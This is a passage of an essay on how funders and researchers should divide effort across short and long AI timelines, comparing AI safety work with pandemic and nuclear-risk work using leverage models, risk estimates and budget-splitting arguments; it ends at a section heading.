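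Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model, where a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. A stronger proposal is to cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

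A halt of ten years or more would almost certainly need an agreement that included China. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that only many years of slowdown could make the risk very small, and that America's lead is much too short to allow this without a deal. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research followed by negotiations. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's leaders say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But the limits they propose could loosen as safety improves.

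Numerical forecasts of a long halt are scarce. The 2023 paper on disruptions gave a 30% chance that people would deliberately slow AI past the paper's deadline, but in its scenario even a small delay could be decisive. A probability of 5% to 15% seems reasonable for a halt of at least ten years. Political support is growing, and a serious accident could speed it up. According to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, so officials can act quickly when they want to. But they stopped sales, while a lasting halt would have to stop research in several countries at once.

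### Whether a society that stops AI would be safer

A treaty would require rival governments to give up a profitable and militarily useful technology and to let each other verify compliance. Governments capable of that might also reduce their nuclear arsenals and control dangerous biological research, which would lower the background hazard. A drop from 0.1% to 0.05% a year would reduce the risk accumulated over a twenty-year halt from two percentage points to one and weaken the case for a large hedge.

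This is a good reply for worlds with a treaty, but a crash, a plateau or a war would not be evidence of such competence. It is also more convincing for nuclear weapons than for pandemics, because inspectors can look for large data centres and specialised chips, whereas a small laboratory is easy to hide. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Governments also do not always learn from disasters, as their weak preparations since Covid show.

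A treaty could also make money spent on the other risks more effective. Governments that had just agreed to inspect data centres would be more willing to discuss inspecting laboratories, and experts with workable proposals could achieve more than they can now. The total risk would be lower, but pandemics would make up a larger share of what remained.

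## Whether work matters more if AI comes early

The value of preparing for transformative AI at a given date depends on the date's probability and on leverage, the expected effect of a unit of work if AI arrives then. The most likely date is therefore not necessarily the best one to plan for. Suppose early AI has a 30% chance and late AI 70%, and work on early AI has four times the leverage. Preparing for early AI is then worth 1.2 units (0.3 × 4) and preparing for late AI 0.7 (0.7 × 1). So someone can concentrate on early AI without believing it is likely, and evidence that AI will probably come late doesn't by itself justify a hedge.

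### Two models from 2015

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how AI safety researchers should divide their effort between AI arriving soon (within twenty years) and later (in the fifty years after that), when almost everyone expected it to take decades. The first model starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard AI safety is. If the problem might take anywhere from ten to ten thousand researcher-years, going from ten to a hundred is about as likely to solve it as going from a hundred to a thousand. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the total work, *r*, so one more unit of work raises it by an amount proportional to 1/*r*.

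Present work may also be badly aimed, because researchers don't know what the eventual systems will be like. Cotton-Barratt multiplies by a factor *n* for the relevance of work done now. If *p* is the probability of each case, S is soon and L is later, the value of work on early AI relative to work on late AI is

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

The last ratio is inverted because each unit of work helps more on a problem that will receive less of it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied the inputs.

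| Input | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later relative to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, later relative to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Work on early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as work on late AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

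This model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. The second model assumes that today's work attracts more, so that the total grows exponentially. If *h* is the work people have already done, one more unit makes the field larger by a fraction 1/*h*, and the field stays larger by that fraction until AI arrives. On a logarithmic scale, a field that is 1% larger has the same advantage whether AI arrives in ten years or in fifty. The arrival date drops out, leaving

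*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S)

This comes to 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on late AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early AI.

The two models disagree because they treat future researchers differently. In the first, late AI will get ten times as much work whatever anyone does now, which makes a unit of work today nearly redundant there. In the second, a unit of work today brings some of those future researchers into the field. Only past work then counts against late AI, and a threefold difference in past work is too small to offset the difference in probability. (The second formula also leaves out relevance. Including the factor of 1.5 would bring the result to 0.99, almost exactly even.)

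Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. The inputs don't support a stronger conclusion, because they came from between five and eight people and the first model's result ranges from 0.12 using all the lowest estimates to 153 using all the highest.

The probabilities have changed a lot since 2015. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, and even a funder with a wide distribution might put the odds of early versus late AI at 70 to 30. With the other inputs unchanged, the first model then gives 35 and the second gives 7, so both favor early AI. But the amount of past work has probably changed too. If people have now done five times as much work on early AI as on late AI, the second model gives about 0.47 and favors late AI again. In 2015 the shortage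 of work on early AI was a reason to do more of it, and a hedger can now make the same argument for late AI, at least within the community that already worries about AI. The first model's result is harder to reverse, because a late world still has more years for people to do the work.

### What success is worth on different timelines

Both models measure the chance of solving the problem, but not how good the future would be afterwards. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, adds this. It separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

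- Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future, for example from preventing a coup carried out with AI, multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, an American company will probably do it, in a world much like today's and without binding international agreements. There would probably be little time to use the new AI workers before superintelligence arrives. By 2035, China may be in the lead, current AI will have spread through the economy, and today's leading companies may have lost their position. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead. Progress after automation is probably slower in the later scenarios, which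 gives institutions more time to react.

Both then estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on avoiding the dangers in the rows above it.

| Probability | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
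| No other catastrophe, such as a war or engineered pandemic, ruins the future | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain successfully | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 for Taylor, and 1.54 times as much for MacAskill. If the two dates are equally likely, a researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should prefer to work on the 2027 timeline only if the same effort would cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill). If 2027 were twice as likely, those thresholds would fall to about 0.65 and 0.77 points.

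The middle date comes out best because the risk of a US coup falls over time while the risk from China rises. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% in 2027 and 7% in 2045. Over the same period, Taylor estimates that the chance of China gaining a decisive advantage rises from 10% to 50%, and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. These estimates imply a total risk of 24% in 2027, with about 19 percentage points from the United States, and about 27% in 2045, with 25 points from China.

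Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in the numbers. They call several of them "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They had originally expected the latest date to look best. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but 2035 still ranks first after the correction. They consider the method more important than the results, which seems right, since disagreement about China or about what counts as good values could reverse the ranking without anyone learning anything new about AI safety.

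The note's practical advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and officials who can reduce takeover risk immediately should probably concentrate on early AI, because they can reduce the risk enough to outweigh the lower value of the future in that case. Funders should focus on AI that arrives closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, and slower progress might let funders hire large numbers of AI workers for safety research. The effective altruism community has also grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six in eight years, though the movement could also fade or change its values. For people trying to improve a future without a takeover, the note tentatively favors focusing on AI that arrives around 2045, when the chance of reaching such a future is higher.

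### The case for concentrating on early AI

In a comment on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research accepted that timelines should be broad, but thought that most people, weighted by the quality of their work, should still focus on the early end. He gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research in less than two and a half years and a 50% chance in less than five. Deferring to other experts did not change these figures much. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, almost double his earlier estimate, and called his guesses unstable.

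Greenblatt gives several reasons for expecting work to matter more if AI comes early. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later. Researchers can aim their work more accurately because less will have changed by the time AI arrives. Early AI is more dangerous, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater. People also tend to think more clearly about a concrete problem than a distant one.

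Greenblatt's argument about transfer is harder for a hedger to answer. He expects work designed for early AI to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas work designed for late AI tends to be less useful if AI comes early. The following invented values show why this matters.

| | Value if AI is early | Value if AI is late |
|---|---|---|
| Work designed for early AI | 10 | 5 |
| Work designed for late AI | 1 | 8 |

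The second project is better if AI comes late, but the first has the higher expected value whenever the chance of early AI is above 25%. If each project were useful only in its own scenario, the threshold would be 44%. Someone who considers early AI unlikely can therefore still have reason to concentrate on it, because that work remains useful if AI comes late. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that switching from short-term to long-term plans is easier than the reverse, because late AI leaves people time to make new plans.

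*Timelines to what?*, a post in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, roughly estimates leverage. It starts with Greenblatt's estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which is later than his forecast for the technology. It then triples the weight on years before 2029 and cuts the weight on years after 2036 to a third.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjusting for leverage |
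|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

In the post's main example, a two-year master's degree makes someone 40% more effective in each later year of a policy career. The degree is worthwhile only if leverage is ignored. The leverage multipliers came from an internal 2024 survey on a slightly different question and, according to the post, may be "totally wrong". The result is very sensitive to them. With multipliers of one and a half and two thirds, the period before 2029 would get 24% and the period after 2036 would get 28%.

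The claim that work does more good in more dangerous worlds also has limits. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of coming early, and its chance of causing a catastrophe is 40% if it comes early and 5% if it comes late. Early AI then adds eight percentage points to the total probability of catastrophe, and late AI adds four. Someone trying to prevent catastrophes should focus mostly on early worlds, even though late AI is four times as likely.

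The danger of early AI is a good reason for most people to concentrate on it, but it may not be for someone who thinks early AI is almost certain to kill everyone. A common model makes the chance of survival, *s*, an S-shaped (logistic) function of total effort, so a little more effort raises *s* in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*). The effect is greatest when *s* is 50% and about a fifth as large when *s* is 5%. Someone that pessimistic about early AI may therefore achieve more by preparing for late AI, where the chance of survival is closer to 50%. Delaney gives this as one reason to act on longer timelines.

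### What slower work loses

Ord argues that the chance of AI arriving first often reduces a slow project's value less than people imagine. A book needs about five years to have an effect. In March 2026, Ord put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of its value. He told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value to the risk of early AI, but would still be worthwhile if it were otherwise ten or a hundred times as effective as the alternative.

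The recent forecasts weaken this reply. If AI has a 60% chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps only 40% of its value and has to be two and a half times as good as a quick project to compete. If early work also has three times the leverage, the book has to be seven and a half times as good. Some projects, such as founding an organisation that grows for decades, are that much better, but most are not. Ord accepts that the greater neglect of AI safety today sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. His guess that the best five-to-ten-year option would remain best about half the time looks high given the newer forecasts.

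His argument does work well against hasty changes of plan. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who abandon projects that would do the most good in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster. The replacement is usually worse, and probably does less good even over the shorter period. A chance of early AI lowers the value of a slow project, but people have to find a faster one before they can compare the two.

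A reader of Delaney argued that if AI comes late, people can do the work for that case later, but work for early AI has to happen now. This is convincing for research that takes two years, but less so for work that has to proceed in stages. Extra money in the final two years can't replace twenty years of building a movement, and the same may be true of some treaties. Forethought also points out that not all work for late worlds can wait without some loss. The argument therefore supports delaying only those parts of a hedge that people could still complete after learning that AI was late.

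Another objection is that preparing for early AI could do harm if AI comes late. Greenblatt expects little such harm, but a critic replied that Anthropic and other companies use the expectation of early AI to justify building more powerful systems. If the early project in the invented example did 2 units of harm in a late world instead of 5 units of good, it would be the better choice only when the chance of early AI was above 53%. The objection is strong against racing to build AI, as it was against Yudkowsky's plan to build superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived, but weak against testing AI models for dangerous behaviour. Cotton-Barratt also warned that a field too closely associated with early AI could lose credibility when the date passed, and then find it harder to get attention for the risks of late AI.

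Another critic thought people were still doing too little about early AI. Many researchers study problems other than AI alignment as though they had decades, without explaining how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. A portfolio can therefore include many people who expect early AI and still be poorly prepared for it. The critic's preferred response to early AI is to pause development.

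Much of the disagreement disappears when the question is what a particular person should work on. Delaney suggests that people inside AI companies and important government offices should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about when AI will arrive. A student will not have much influence in 2027.

### Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war

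Nearly all of this literature compares one kind of AI work with another. The method of multiplying probability by leverage also applies to pandemics and nuclear war, but the conclusion that work has more leverage if AI comes early mostly doesn't.

AI safety research has to be ready when dangerous AI arrives, whereas a pandemic defence does some good every year until AI makes it unnecessary or useless. A defence that takes three years to build gives two years of protection if transformative AI arrives in year five, but 47 years if it arrives in year fifty. If the yearly risk is constant and the defence lasts, the same work does more than twenty times as much good when AI arrives late. With a 70% chance of the early date and a 30% chance of the late one, the expected protection is 15.5 years, and 91% of it comes from the late case. If the defence wears out after ten years, the late case still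 accounts for about two thirds of the expected protection.

Early AI therefore undercuts much of this work without making it worthless. AI safety may still outweigh it, and an appendix in Cotton-Barratt gives a way to compare the two. For any two risks A and B,

*v*(A)/*v*(B) = *p*(A)/*p*(B) × *c*(A)/*c*(B) × *n*(A)/*n*(B) × *r*(B)/*r*(A)

The new term, *c*, reflects uncertainty about difficulty. If a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere across three orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in work raises the chance of solving it by about 33 percentage points. If the range is six orders of magnitude, the increase is about 17 points, so even this large a difference in range changes the answer by only a factor of two.

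Ord's risk estimates are rough stand-ins for the probabilities. By these estimates, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics over a century, so with *c* and *n* equal, the next dollar does more good against pandemics only if AI will receive more than three times as much relevant work. With the 70% and 30% chances applied, and AI risk kept at 10% on both dates, the gap widens. If pandemic risk is spread evenly over time, an average of about 0.6% remains before AI arrives. AI is then sixteen times as dangerous, and pandemics are the better choice only if AI safety will receive more than sixteen times as much work, or eight times if AI's difficulty is twice as uncertain. For nuclear war, the threshold is about 540 times as much work.

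These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the results substantially. They also leave out deaths in wars and pandemics from which humanity would recover. Even so, they suggest there is a plausible case for spending part of an existential-risk budget on pandemic prevention when belief in short timelines has drawn most of the money towards AI. The case for nuclear work is much weaker if it rests on Ord's direct estimate alone.

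The table in the Forethought note supports the same conclusion. By Taylor's figures for 2035, removing every catastrophe in the second row would raise the value of the future by about 4%, while removing extreme concentration of power would raise it by 25%. These figures are upper limits on what the work could achieve and don't measure returns per dollar. The risks in the second row may be cheaper to reduce if they are more neglected. Work on the other risks also protects the gains from AI safety, because preventing a takeover is worth much less if a pandemic then destroys civilisation.

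Work can also reduce these risks somewhat if AI comes early. MacAskill and Taylor suggest that engineered pandemics and great-power war may become more likely in the years just before superintelligence. Ord told Wiblin that if the United States came close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. An agreement that lowered the risk of such a strike could matter as much in 2028 as any AI safety research, provided that diplomats could conclude it in time. A fifteen-year programme of warhead reductions could be completed in time only if AI came late.

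## When uncertainty justifies splitting a budget

Investors who can't tell which companies will do well buy shares in many of them, mainly to avoid ruin. Losing a first home hurts more than gaining a second one helps. A funder who cares only about the expected amount of good doesn't have this reason to spread money, although advice to hedge against late AI often sounds like investment advice. For that funder, the thousandth person saved matters as much as the first, so an even chance of saving 200 people is exactly as good as saving 100 for certain.

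The economist Steven Landsburg compared ordinary donors with investors in a 1997 *Slate* article. *Philanthropic diversification*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the article as a "simple argument for donating to only one charity". An investor who buys some technology shares has fixed the problem of owning none and can turn to other investments, but a donor who gives $100 to fight hunger leaves hunger almost as large as before. If hunger was the donor's best guess at where to give the first $100, it is still the best guess for the second, however unsure the donor is.

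In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), a debate on Scott Alexander's blog, Scott objected that Ozy's case for variety mixed up aversion to disaster with the search for low-hanging fruit (diminishing returns). The distinction is also useful for AI timelines, where diminishing returns give large funders a good reason to split a budget, but aversion to disaster is a much more doubtful one.

### Constant and diminishing returns

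Suppose a funder is choosing between AI work and work on other risks, such as pandemics. The invented weights below show how much good the next dollar does when both kinds of work have received equal funding.

| | Early world | Late world |
|---|---|---|
| AI work | 10 | 4 |
| Work on other risks | 1 | 4 |

If late worlds are 30% likely, AI work has an expected weight of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and other work has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. With constant returns, the last dollar does as much good as the first, so the whole budget goes to AI work. It would still all go there if late worlds were 90% likely, because the weights would be 4.6 and 3.7.

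If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to *w*/*x*, where *w* is a cause's expected weight and *x* is the money it has received. The funder should therefore split the budget in proportion to the causes' weights, so that the next dollar does equal good in either one. Other risks then get 1.9/(8.2 + 1.9), or about 19% of the budget.

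Returns may diminish more slowly or more quickly than this. If the good done grows with the square root of spending, the value of the next dollar halves only when spending quadruples. In the steepest case below, that value falls to a quarter when spending doubles.

| Chance of a late world | Other risks' share, square-root returns | Logarithmic returns | Steeper returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 9% | 24% |
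| 10% | 2% | 12% | 27% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% | 32% |
| 50% | 11% | 26% | 37% |

How quickly good grants run out matters as much as the timeline, though people argue about it far less. Under logarithmic returns, raising the chance of a late world from 10% to 50% adds 14 percentage points to the share of the budget for other risks. At a 30% chance, moving from square-root to logarithmic returns adds the same amount.

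Under logarithmic returns, other risks get 19% of the budget in the table. They would get 9% even if the funder were certain that AI would come early, so only the remaining 10 percentage points are a hedge against AI coming late. Timeline uncertainty affects the split only by changing the expected weights, so a funder who was certain that the weights were 8.2 and 1.9 would divide the money the same way.

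The share doesn't have to be exact. With logarithmic returns and a 30% chance of a late world, giving other risks 10% or 30% of the budget instead of 19% does about as much damage as losing 3% of the budget. Giving them 1% does about as much damage as losing a third of it. Even a funder who is unsure of the right share therefore has a strong reason to avoid nearly abandoning a cause.

### Money that other people spend

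The 19% is a target for everyone's combined spending. The same forecast and weights can therefore justify very different budgets for a funder, depending on what others spend. Suppose a funder has $100 million, and others already spend $300 million on AI and $100 million on other risks. The total will be $500 million, so the target for other risks is $94 million. Others' spending already exceeds that target, so the funder should give everything to AI. If others instead spend $380 million on AI and only $20 million on other risks, spending on other risks is $74 million short of the same target, so the funder should give most of the money to other risks.

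A small donor should hardly ever split. If other donors spend $400 million in total, a donor with $1 million can reach the target by splitting only if other risks already receive between about $74.4 million and $75.4 million. The whole gift should go to other risks if they receive less than that, and to AI if they receive more. As in Landsburg's argument, a small gift barely changes the value of the next dollar. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, similarly concludes that the most persuasive reasons for giving to several charities apply to large grant-making institutions.

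Funders often can't easily tell which existing spending to count. Governments spend heavily on public health, but much of that would do little against an engineered pathogen. In the first example, if only a fifth of the $100 million spent on other risks is relevant to existential risk, only $20 million counts. The total then falls to $420 million and the target for other risks falls to $79 million, so the funder should give $59 million to other risks instead of nothing.

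Other funders may also adjust their giving in response. If a large foundation is aiming for the same 19%, a donor's extra $1 million for pandemics may lead the foundation to move $1 million of its own to AI, so the donor has indirectly paid for AI work. A gift changes the balance between causes only when the other funders have different targets or don't adjust.

### When chances of survival multiply

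The weights above treat each kind of work separately, but humanity has to survive every risk. If *a* is the chance of an AI catastrophe, *b* is the chance of any other existential catastrophe, and the two are independent, the chance of surviving both is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Cutting *b* by one percentage point raises the chance of overall survival by 1 − *a* points, so work on pandemics is worth more when AI is safer. The table shows how many percentage points cutting each risk by one point adds to overall survival when the other risks total 3%.

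| AI risk | Gain from cutting AI risk | Gain from cutting other risks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Although success against each risk makes work on the other more valuable, the larger risk should still come first if removing a percentage point of either costs the same. When AI risk is 90%, removing a point of it is worth almost ten times as much as removing a point of the remaining risk. At 10%, close to Ord's estimate, it is worth only 8% more, and the cost of removing each point matters far more.

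Because the chances of surviving each risk multiply, splitting a budget is favored when the risks are of similar size and the budget is large enough to change them a lot. Suppose two risks stand at 50% each and a funder can remove 40 percentage points in total. Spending everything on one gives a survival chance of 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. An even split gives 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Few funders can reduce existential risks that much, so for most of them multiplication makes the level of AI risk relevant but gives little reason to split.

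If AI risk is lower in worlds where advanced AI arrives late, those worlds matter somewhat more for work on other risks. Suppose the AI risk is 40% in early worlds and 5% in late ones. A pandemic programme removes half a percentage point of risk in early worlds, where it has little time to work, and three points in late ones. With a 30% chance of a late world, the programme raises the overall chance of survival by about 1.07 points. A funder who averaged the programme's effect and the chance of surviving AI separately, then multiplied them, would get only 0.88, because that method ignores that the programme removes more risk in the worlds where AI is less dangerous.

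### Risk aversion, ambiguity and regret

Some people would split a budget even with constant returns, because they dislike the chance of having achieved nothing. Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that this attitude can be rational and a good reason to divide gifts between charities. An ordinary expected-value calculation can start with the value of the worst outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and add each possible improvement multiplied by its probability. In Buchak's theory, a risk-avoidant person gives the improvement less weight than its probability. In one of her examples, the weight is the square of the probability, so an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and a 40% chance gets 0.16.

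Suppose there is a 60% chance that advanced AI arrives early. AI work does 10 units of good if it arrives early and none if it arrives late, and pandemic work does the reverse. Squaring the probabilities changes the best choice.

| Budget | Good if AI is early | Good if AI is late | Expected good | Risk-weighted good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on AI | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
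| All on pandemics | 0 | 10 | 4 | 1.6 |

The risk-averse funder splits the money, giving up one unit of expected good in return for certainty. But if the chance of an early world rises above about 71%, the same funder will put everything into AI.

Buchak treats ambiguity separately. People may be unable to settle on one probability, for instance because forecasters disagree and averaging their estimates seems unjustified. AI timelines fit this description well. If the chance of an early world could be anything from 30% to 80%, the expected good from spending everything on AI could be as low as 3 units, and from spending everything on pandemics as low as 2. The even split gives 5 throughout the range, so someone who judges each option by its lowest expected value will choose the split.

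Snowden rejects risk aversion in choices made for other people. Suppose one grant has a 60% chance of protecting two towns and otherwise protects neither, while a second is certain to protect one of them, chosen by coin toss. The risk-avoidant funder above prefers the second grant, which gives the funder a more reliable record of achievement. But every resident would prefer the first, because the second gives each town only a 50% chance of protection.

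The even split also reduces uncertainty only about how much difference the funder makes, not about how well the world goes. If early worlds are more dangerous, a funder who most wants to avoid terrible outcomes for humanity should give those worlds extra weight, and would probably spend *more* on AI. Risk aversion supports a late-world hedge only if the funder cares about having personally achieved something, which is a weak reason to move money away from people who need protection.

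Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what the funder achieved and the most the same money could have achieved. Suppose the whole budget would do 10 units of good if spent on AI work, but only in early worlds, and 4 units if spent on pandemic work, but only in late worlds. If pandemics get a share *s* of the budget, the regret is 10*s* in an early world and 4(1 − *s*) in a late one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when pandemics get 4/14 of the budget, or 29%. The calculation doesn't use probabilities, so pandemics get 29% whether the chance of a late world is 1% or 60%. This makes the rule a poor way to respond to forecasts.

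The rule does not always favor a hedge, either. With constant returns and the earlier weights of 10, 1, 4 and 4, AI work is never worse than the alternative, so spending everything on AI minimises regret.

Ord objects to basing decisions on the regret people expect to feel. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the transcript of his interview with Wiblin, he imagines finishing a book and watching transformative AI arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel awful, but writing the book might still have been the best choice given what he knew. He thinks many people avoid slow projects because they dread feeling like "a chump", and that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding this way. This dread pushes them towards work that produces results quickly, so regret can shrink a hedge against long timelines as easily as enlarge it.

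### Why communities diversify and people specialise

Diminishing returns depend mostly on the total effort going into a problem, so the community as a whole should split its budget. Most individuals, like the donor with $1 million, give too little to use up the best opportunities in any field. In Ozy and Scott's debate, Ozy thought most people should give to only one charity, but different people should choose different ones.

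People also have reason to specialise because they are good at different things. Suppose a virologist can do 5 units of pandemic work or 2 of AI work in a year, and a programmer can do 1 of pandemic work or 6 of AI work. If both hedge by splitting the year evenly, together they produce 3 units of pandemic work and 4 of AI work. If both specialise, they produce 5 and 6. Splitting a career also means learning two fields, which reduces the output from hedging further.

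Cotton-Barratt (2017) applied this reasoning to AI timelines in a talk to effective altruists. He described four scenarios, in which advanced AI arrives within 10 years, in 10 to 25, in 25 to 60, or later. He advised against looking only for work that seems useful in all of them, because people notice some of the best opportunities only when they picture a particular scenario. He also saw a problem with everyone choosing the scenario with the highest probability multiplied by leverage, because leverage differs between people and falls as others take the best opportunities.

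In Cotton-Barratt's alternative, the community first discusses how likely each scenario is, how much leverage it has there, and how quickly returns diminish. Each person then asks where the actual portfolio falls short of the ideal one and which gap they are unusually well placed to fill. Most projects should have one main scenario in mind, while avoiding harm in the others. He extends the idea to people who aren't working yet. If AI is decades away, future researchers will see the technical problems more clearly, so people today have the advantage in building institutions that grow over time.

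The first stage is difficult in practice. Ord admits in *Broad Timelines* that he isn't sure whether people working on AI risk are betting too heavily on early AI, because it is hard to know the full portfolio of work. Without that information, specialists can't tell which gaps remain.

Donors who read the same forecasts may also all move their money at once. *Diversity In Giving* (2011) quotes a friend's suggestion that if people's choices are correlated, individuals should diversify after all or add some randomness to their choices. Suppose 100 donors with $1 million each read the same article and learn that pandemic work is $20 million short. If they all give the full amount, it gets $100 million. If each donor instead has a one-in-five chance of giving the full amount, it gets $20 million on average, usually within about $4 million either way. It would also work for each donor to give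 a fifth of their money, or for all of them to use a shared fund with one manager.

### Holding assets that follow AI

A donor who plans to give over many years can also hedge through investments. *Mission hedging* means holding assets that gain value when the problem gets worse, so the donor has more money when money does the most good. For a donor worried about AI, the obvious candidates are shares in AI companies, which should rise if AI advances quickly.

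Across both kinds of work, the weights given above add up to 11 in an early world and 8 in a late one. If returns are logarithmic and the donor can bet on AI's arrival at fair odds, the best plan is to have 11/8 as much money in the early world as in the late one, or about 38% more. But money that arrives just before transformative AI may be impossible to spend well. If that halves the early total to 5.5, the donor should aim to be richer in the late world instead.

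Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruistic donors, examined the idea in 2022. He compared AI-related shares with an ordinary diversified portfolio, which the donor could enlarge with borrowed money. In his main model, the value of each extra dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. The result depended mostly on how much the pace of AI progress varies from year to year, and how closely the shares follow it. (A correlation of 1 would mean they move together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

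| Yearly variation in AI progress | Correlation at which the hedge beats a global market portfolio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Less than 10% | No plausible value |

Dickens's estimates of the variation ranged from about 4% to 20%. He expected a simple basket of shares to have a correlation of about 0.2, or 0.3 at best, and doubted that any affordable hedge could exceed 0.5. Mission hedging therefore usually did worse than ordinary investing, and under all his main assumptions it did worse than a portfolio tilted towards types of shares that have historically earned more. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not add to such a hedge.

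The main reason is that a diversified portfolio earns more for the same amount of risk, and the hedge has to make up the difference before it helps. A baker with a 10% profit margin loses half the profit if wheat becomes 5% more expensive, so insurance against wheat prices is worth a lot, but a 5% change in AI progress makes a donor's money only slightly more valuable. In another of Dickens's models, where wealth simply grows until transformative AI arrives, mission hedging lost under every reasonable set of inputs.

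He called the link between AI progress and the value of money a weak point and said he had more or less made it up. The correlations also come from a time when AI was a small part of the business of most large companies working on it, so shares may follow AI progress more closely now. Someone who thinks the market underestimates AI has an ordinary reason to buy the shares, though the purchase might also help the companies move faster.

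By the same reasoning, donors who want to fund other risks if AI is late have reason to avoid AI shares, which would probably do badly in that case. *The risk of concentrating wealth in a single asset* also recommends that altruistic investors consider the combined holdings of everyone who shares their aims. If the largest donors already hold a lot of AI shares, a smaller donor can balance them by holding other assets. Selling shares to diversify may mean paying capital gains tax, and the page estimates that the benefits take about three to ten years to outweigh the tax. That delay matters less for this hedge than for most plans, because the donor needs the money only if AI is late.

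## Separate budgets for worldviews or one expected-value calculation

So far, the funder in these examples has measured all work on one scale and spent each dollar where it should do the most good. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, instead divides its money into separate budgets, or buckets, for several sets of beliefs and values. Each bucket funds whatever does the most good by the standards of its set. The foundation calls this worldview diversification. A funder worried about late AI could likewise reserve a bucket for the view that AI will come late. Whether that makes sense depends on what the separate budgets are for.

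### Why Open Philanthropy divided its money

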